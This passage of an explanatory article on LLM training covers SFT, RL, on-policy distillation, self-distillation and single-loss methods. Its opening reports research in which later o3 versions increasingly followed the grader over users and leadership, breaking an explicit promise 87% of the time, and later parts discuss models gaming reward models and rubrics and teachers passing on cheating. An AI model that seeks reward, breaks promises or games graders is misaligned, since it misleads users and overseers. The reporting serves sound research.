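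Their method puts the two in conflict. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents that describe what different parties prefer, without describing how any AI system behaves. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python and users prefer explicit loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is the share of programs in the compact style, the gap is

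$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader for, users against}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p$ is the log-odds of $p$. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. The team put this information in training documents because a capable model may recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

They first tried the method on copies of GPT-OSS 120B that they had trained to please one party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during an RL run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader rather than users or OpenAI's leadership, though the strength of the trend varied.

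In the most striking test, the model could finish its task only by breaking an explicit promise it had made. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and a leadership that values honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
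| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A specific sensitivity to the grader explains the widening gap better than a general improvement in how later models absorb documents. Better absorption would widen every gap, but the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved. Højmark and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS 120B became much more sensitive to the grader after training in reward hacking: the average shift in its behavior rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

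The results cover only the tasks tested, nearly all of them in coding, and versions of o3 that OpenAI did not release. The documents might also favor one party in a way the team overlooked. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for this result to show what caused the o3 trend.

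*Physics of RL* proposes that variety in the training environments is one cause. A trick that works in one environment may be useless in the next, but reasoning about the grader can help in all of them. For example, suppose the model starts out 100 times as likely, in any one environment, to use a local trick as to reason about the grader, and both earn the same reward. A run has 1,000 updates, and each update that rewards a strategy adds 0.01 to the logarithm of its weight.

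| Environments in the run | Updates favoring each local trick | Updates favoring grader reasoning | Grader reasoning to local trick, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 100 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 81 to 1 |

With the same amount of training, a greater variety of environments favors a strategy that works in all of them. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start. This result assumes that what a language model learns about graders in one environment carries over perfectly to the others, which may not be true in real training. The same logic would favor an honest general strategy, such as reading the task carefully, if it earned as much reward. Most of the argument so far has been qualitative, but Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers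 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring these pressures in real training runs.

Cheating may be declining. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A decline would not settle whether models seek reward, because a model that had learned which hacks graders now penalize would also cheat less.

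### Tasks with no answer key

For a story or a piece of advice, the score has to come from a judge, such as an RLHF reward model, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's errors. Suppose a reward model is accurate except for one trick, which appears in 1 answer in 1,000 and earns a worthless answer the top score. If a program picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, it picks one with the trick 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 answers, that rises to 63%, and with 5,000, to over 99%. The average score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is called over-optimization, and DeepSeek ran into it in its longer run on preference-based rewards.

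When a task also has a checkable answer, correctness can take priority. *G3PO* ranks the attempts in a group by correctness first, then by the score from a process reward model, a learned model that grades the steps of a solution. The best-ranked of $G$ attempts gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. In a group of six with three correct attempts, a wrong attempt with the highest score ranks fourth and gets −0.4, whereas ranking by the learned score alone would have given it +2.

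| Reward used to train Qwen2.5 7B | Judging bias in clinical trials | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 60.0% |
| Correct answers | 57.7% | 62.7% |
| Learned score | 54.7% | unusable output |
| Correct answers, then learned score | 59.5% | 65.2% |

The learned score is useful as a tiebreaker but risky as the only guide. The methods also calculate advantages differently, but the combined ranking beat weighted sums of the same two rewards too. If every attempt in a group is wrong, the formula ranks them by the learned score alone, and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets +2. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO would learn nothing from that group, which may be safer.

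Another approach is to improve the judge. *RM-R1* (2025) uses RL to train reward models that write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. When RL started directly from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the responses grew longer but the reward fell sharply near the end of training. Training was much steadier when the model had first learned from another model's reasoning. So the judge needs the same kind of preparation as the model it will grade, and because it is also a learned model, it still makes errors.

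A rubric makes the standard explicit by listing written criteria, such as whether a story's ending follows from its events, for a language model to check an answer against. This is easier to inspect than a single number from a reward model, but the grader can still miss flaws. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3 4B, which was trained directly on such scores for story writing. In one story, a string of underscores and symbols appeared where the text should have said how long a reporter had covered small-town oddities. The model's score for repeated phrases, where lower is better, also rose from 11.51 to 13.58.

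The paper's own method, which compares stories in pairs and adjusts the difficulty during training, lowered the repetition score to 7.52. This removes one common symptom of gaming the judge, but only readers can decide whether the stories are better.

### What imitation controls instead

With SFT, a developer can read the training answers in advance and remove any that cheat or ramble. This isn't possible with RL, because the model writes its answers during training.

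But imitation gives the developer control over only the text in the dataset, and a model can depart from that text when it generates its own. In the maze experiments, models trained only on correct search records still wrote invalid ones, sometimes followed by a correct path. Imitation can also teach behavior the developer did not intend. Training on the documents about reward hacking raised the misbehavior scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any RL, although the smaller models' scores did not change significantly.

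Imitation also teaches a model the mistakes in its training data. Suppose 5% of the programs in a dataset contain an error that the tests would catch, and another 5% contain an error that the tests would miss. A model that copies the dataset faithfully will make both errors at those rates. RL with those tests removes the first error but doesn't penalize the second, and will make it more common if the faulty program is easier to write. Filtering the dataset with the tests would also leave the second error in place, so removing it requires a better test or a person who reads the code.

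## Are the three stages still separate?

Developers already use a verifier in SFT when they filter a dataset with tests and fine-tune on the examples that pass. Since late 2025, developers have combined the stages more closely by scoring a model's own text token by token, using a model as its own teacher, and rewarding reasoning during pre-training. One research group now runs the whole process with a single loss.

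### A teacher that marks every token

On-policy distillation combines features of RL and SFT. A student model trains on text it writes itself, as in RL, and a teacher model's probabilities give it a target at every token, as in SFT.

The idea comes from DAgger, in which an expert corrects a learner in the situations the learner reaches. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, adapted it to text with the loss

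$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The training program treats the sampled text as fixed. The student therefore learns to agree with the teacher at the positions it reached, and gets no credit for steering toward positions where agreement is easy.

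In the more general version, a setting $\lambda$ fixes the share of training text that the student writes. The method is ordinary distillation on a fixed dataset when $\lambda$ is 0 and fully on-policy when it is 1. The students were small T5 models from Google with 77 million to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. On-policy students improved about twice as much as students trained with earlier forms of distillation (2.1 times as much on summarization, 1.7 on translation and 1.9 on arithmetic). All the students had been through SFT first, because a teacher can give little useful feedback on text that makes no sense.

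In October 2025, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* described a version that fits into existing RL software. It uses reverse KL and looks only at the token the student actually wrote, which gets the advantage

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the advantage is −2.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero. In a program that already penalizes drift from a reference model, an engineer only has to replace the reference model with the teacher.

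One of the company's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. GRPO would have given every token in that attempt the same score.

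### How much cheaper is it than RL?

Thinking Machines published three comparisons of training compute, and they measure different things. The first comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which applied both methods to a model already trained on a teacher model's solutions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's text | 55.0% | not reported |
| the same, then RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
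| the same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

For the second, the company ran its own experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 updates of on-policy distillation then brought it to 70%. The company extrapolated the SFT trend and estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, SFT would take 9 times as much computation as distillation if the teacher's solutions already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher still had to generate them. Both figures depend on the trend continuing well beyond the data.

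The third figure, 50 to 100 times, is the largest. The company trained a base model with RL, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 updates, while RL had taken 70. The figure leaves out the RL run that produced the teacher, so it doesn't measure the compute needed to get the same ability without RL. The Qwen team's GPU-hours also leave out the teacher's training. The copy's fast progress suggests that RL uses most of its compute to find a good policy and very little to store it, which fits the earlier finding that a tiny LoRA add-on can hold what RL teaches.

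Much of the method's efficiency in these comparisons may come from having a target at every token rather than from using the student's own text. In controlled tests by Piskorz and colleagues, the teacher's text worked about as well.

### Many specialists, one final model

Distillation became the last step of several large training pipelines in 2026. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Training one model with RL on many subjects tends to produce a seesaw, in which gains in one skill bring losses in another. Xiaomi therefore gave the model ordinary SFT, ran RL separately for areas such as mathematics, coding, web search and safety, and then had the resulting specialists teach a single student. Each prompt goes to the teacher for its subject, and each token's advantage is

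$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{specialist}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

The second term can be an ordinary GRPO advantage, so one update can combine a teacher's score for the token with a verifier's score for the whole attempt.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
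| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

On ten of the report's twelve benchmarks, the student finished above its best teacher or within a point of it. The exceptions are the last two rows. In web research, the student closed only a third of the gap to its teacher. In creative writing, it had no better teacher than itself, and distillation lowered its score by about four points.

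DeepSeek went further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists "entirely replaced" the stage that had trained DeepSeek's previous model with RL on many subjects at once. RL now comes earlier in the pipeline, where each specialist goes through SFT and then GRPO, and each run can have its own prompts and rewards.

DeepSeek also compares the student's and teacher's full distributions over the vocabulary at each position, because judging only the sampled token gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. If the student samples a token that the teacher considers unlikely, the simpler method only lowers that token's probability. The full comparison also identifies the tokens that the teacher considers more likely.

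Others have varied the recipe. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model, using agreement with the teacher as the only objective. *Micius-Flash* (2026), from November, uses four specialists and computes forward KL over the teacher's 32 most probable tokens, grouping the rest together. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also had more than ten teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

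A stronger teacher can make training worse. *MOPD* (2026) tested the recipe on Qwen3-30B-A3B, first using specialists trained from the same starting point as the student, then using a much larger Qwen3 model as the mathematics teacher. Training was smooth with the specialists but became unstable with the larger model. With one version of the loss, training collapsed after about 18 updates, and two benchmark scores fell from 52 and 65 to below 1. Small students had similar trouble learning from strong models' long reasoning traces, and the problem remained in *MOPD* even though the student wrote the text itself.

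Training a student only to match its teachers also does little to push it beyond them. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 keeps the outcome reward for this reason. Its teachers also include a frozen copy of the student, which keeps the model from changing much on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar outputs.

### A model as its own teacher

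An earlier version of a model can also restore abilities that later training damaged. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of its internal documents and general chat. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company-question score to 41%.

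The teacher can even be a copy of the current model, if its prompt includes information that the student's does not. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put an expert's demonstration $c$ in the teacher's prompt. The student is given only the question, writes its own answer, and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

They show that this amounts to RL with a hidden reward. When RL includes a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best next policy $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_k(y \mid x)\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\pi_k$ is the current policy. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_k)$ plus a constant. Nobody knows $\pi^*$, so they assume that the model behaves like it after reading a demonstration. Leaving out the constants, which do not affect the best policy, the reward becomes

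$$r(y, x, c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

An answer earns a high reward if the demonstration makes the model much more likely to write that answer. SFT trains the student to copy the demonstration, whereas this method uses it to judge the student's text.

The assumption held up in a test on choosing the right software tool for a request. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems unaided and 100% with a demonstration in the prompt. The model could also have scored 100% by copying the answer, so the team read 50 of its reasoning traces and found them all sound. The model with the demonstration was also closer to the original than an SFT model was, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26. When the team taught one model three skills in a row, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills and SFT did not.

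There are two reasons not to read too much into this. The team got its best results with forward KL, although the derivation calls for reverse KL, so the method used in practice only roughly matches the RL method in the proof. And when Karan and colleagues tried self-distillation with expert solutions on medical questions, the model still lost about ten points on its earlier abilities.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) replaced the demonstration with feedback on the attempt, such as an error message. The model writes an answer, the program runs it, and the same model rereads its answer with the feedback in the prompt. In one example, the model writes a Python function to list the numbers from 1 to $n$, using `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the model gave the plus sign a probability of 0.9 before the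 feedback and 0.1 after it. The plus sign's advantage is then $\log(0.1/0.9)$, or about −2.2, while tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get about zero. This brings RL closer to the student in Karpathy's textbook comparison, who can go back and find the faulty line.

On programming problems with error messages, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with an improved form of GRPO. The method matched the improved GRPO's final score with a quarter as many rollouts. When there are no error messages, the method instead shows the model a successful attempt from the same group. In that setting, it averaged about 70% across five subjects and two models after five hours of training, compared with 67% for GRPO. That lead is fragile, because GRPO was ahead in three of the ten comparisons and one comparison, chemistry with Olmo 3, accounts for about 70% of the difference in the averages.

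The method may help most on problems where every attempt fails. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, but 16 different error messages still contain information. On very hard programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on each problem separately and found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. The method relies on the model's ability to interpret the feedback, and its advantage over GRPO grew with model size.

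### Rewards during pre-training

RL has also moved in the other direction, into the first stage. Two methods from 2025, Reinforcement Pre-Training from Microsoft researchers and RLP from NVIDIA, have the model write some reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary document. Reinforcement Pre-Training rewards a prediction that matches the document. RLP instead measures how much the reasoning $c$ helped:

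$$r(c) = \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t}, c) - \log \bar\pi(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

Here $z_t$ is the true next token and $\bar\pi$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. If the reasoning raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is 1.1. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69.

Every document then supplies its own answers, and nobody has to collect questions. But if a document contains a mistake, such as an arithmetic error, the reward favors reasoning that predicts the mistake. Writing a paragraph of reasoning to predict one token also takes a lot of compute, and for many tokens it can't help much. A network with random parameters can't write useful reasoning, so some ordinary pre-training still has to come first.

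### One loss for every stage

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, argue that the stages never needed separate algorithms. They start from the result behind rejection sampling, that the average SFT update over correct rollouts is the gradient of the log success probability. An RL update that follows this gradient is therefore one SFT step on rollouts that the model has just generated and the verifier has filtered, with the dataset held fixed during the update.

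Since every stage now has the same loss, one batch can contain all the kinds of text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_s \lambda_s\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim s}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The sources $s$ are documents, worked examples and correct rollouts, and their shares $\lambda_s$ add up to 1. Conventional training is the special case where one source at a time has a share of 1. In practice, the program weights each token.

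| Text | Weight on the prompt | Weight on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document | no separate prompt | 1 |
| Worked example | 0 | 1 |
| Correct rollout | 0 | $1/\hat p$ |
| Failed rollout | 0 | 0 |

Here $\hat p$ is the fraction of that prompt's rollouts that succeeded. If 4 of 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of 4, and if only one succeeds, it gets a weight of 16, so both prompts have the same total weight. A prompt with no successes gets no weight. On average, a prompt's total weight is proportional to its pass@$N$, where $N$ is the number of rollouts per prompt. When $N = 1$, pass@$N$ is the success rate, and the method becomes plain RL.

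The derivation covers only some forms of RL. No weight in the table is negative, so training never makes the tokens of a failed rollout less likely, whereas GRPO does. In earlier experiments, learning from failures helped keep a model's attempts varied.

### Does mixing the stages work better?

In their main experiment, Song and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch, using 20 billion tokens of text, 510 million tokens of worked logic puzzles, and RL on new combinations of the puzzles' steps. The conventional models went through these stages in order. For the mixed models, the researchers introduced the worked puzzles during the last part of pre-training and kept using them throughout RL.

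After the same number of RL updates, the best mixed model beat the best conventional one, including on puzzles larger than any in training. Before RL, the conventional model had been more accurate on the basic puzzles than any mixed model, so a developer choosing between them at that point would have picked the wrong one. Mixing also kept loss on ordinary text about where pre-training had left it, while the conventional models' loss rose.

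The comparison is somewhat biased toward mixing. The team tried 25 combinations of mixed data and only six conventional setups, and the best of 25 is more likely to have scored well by chance than the best of six. The conventional models were also more accurate than the mixed ones at intermediate budgets of total computing.

A second experiment used a 760-million-parameter model that had already completed pre-training and mid-training. During RL on mathematics, the team added web text, mathematics, code and reasoning traces to the rollouts, making up as much as about 5% of the tokens in each batch. Accuracy in mathematics hardly changed, and the model forgot less. Its accuracy in programming fell as the share of added data rose. But when the team later gave all the models RL on programming, every model trained with the added data ended up more accurate than the one trained without it. A stronger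 KL penalty, which is the usual way to limit drift, did not reproduce these benefits.

These models are tiny by current standards, and OpenAI had already mixed pre-training updates into the RL for InstructGPT. Song and colleagues' contribution is to make the mixture a single adjustable quantity. Even so, rollouts begin only after a long stretch of training on ordinary text, and they acknowledge that adapting a finished model to a new task will still need a separate stage.

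### Is there still an untouched base model?

Models are now often trained on reasoning traces before RL begins. About 5% of MiMo-V2-Flash's 4 trillion mid-training tokens, or roughly 200 billion, were synthetic reasoning data. That is more than a hundred times the text in DeepSeek-R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples, if those averaged 2,000 tokens each.

The pipeline also runs in a loop. Xiaomi's specialized models wrote the answers for its SFT stage, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* proposes putting the distilled student back through RL to produce better specialists. A model trained with RL then supplies the SFT data for the next model, and its outputs can end up in a later model's pretraining data. Developers can still try to keep machine-written reasoning out, as with MAI-Thinking-1, but this now takes deliberate effort. For most models, the label "base" identifies a position in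 the pipeline but gives little information about the training data.

### What still tells the methods apart?

The loss function no longer separates the three stages. Cross-entropy can express a form of RL, and an RL program can carry out distillation after a one-line change. The order of the stages still matters in practice because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from rewards, but training can return to any stage later.

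Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, suggests asking separately where the text and the training signal come from. These two questions sort the methods fairly well.

| Method | Who writes the text | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | mostly people | each token of the text |
| SFT | a person or another model | each token of the text |
| RL with a verifier | the current model | one verdict per attempt |
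| On-policy distillation | the current model | a teacher's view of each token |
| Self-distillation | the current model | its own view of each token, with more information |
| RLP | people write the document, the model the reasoning | the document's next token |

Nie's small experiment illustrates why the first question matters. Aggressive SFT damaged a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model, lowering its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 43.6% to 36.4%. Nie then used the damaged model to teach a student on text the student had generated. The student scored 43.0% on MMLU and beat its teacher on grade-school mathematics, 46.6% to 42.0%. The student may simply have stayed closer to the undamaged original, but that is the benefit researchers claim for on-policy text.

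A model may write only part of the text it trains on, though. In that experiment the teacher continued the student's unfinished answers, so both wrote the training text, and a version that used only the teacher's next-token probabilities scored only 4% on the mathematics test. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, trained a model on answers from ten earlier versions of itself, saved during an SFT run, mixed with some of the original reference answers. This text was close enough to the model's own to preserve the variety of its answers without a reward or verifier. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a pass@100 of 74.0% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 66.0% for ordinary SFT and 73.9% for GRPO.

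The second question draws a clearer distinction, because the training signal limits which mistakes training can correct. A test suite can reject an answer that every available model rates as correct, while a teacher model can only pass on its own judgment. Thinking Machines calls its distillation reward "unhackable", meaning that a high score always corresponds to behavior the teacher finds probable. But if the teacher is a specialist that learned to cheat on its tests during RL, it assigns high probability to cheating. The final model can then learn to cheat during distillation, even though that stage has no tests, and a developer looking for the cause has to examine the rewards that trained the teacher.
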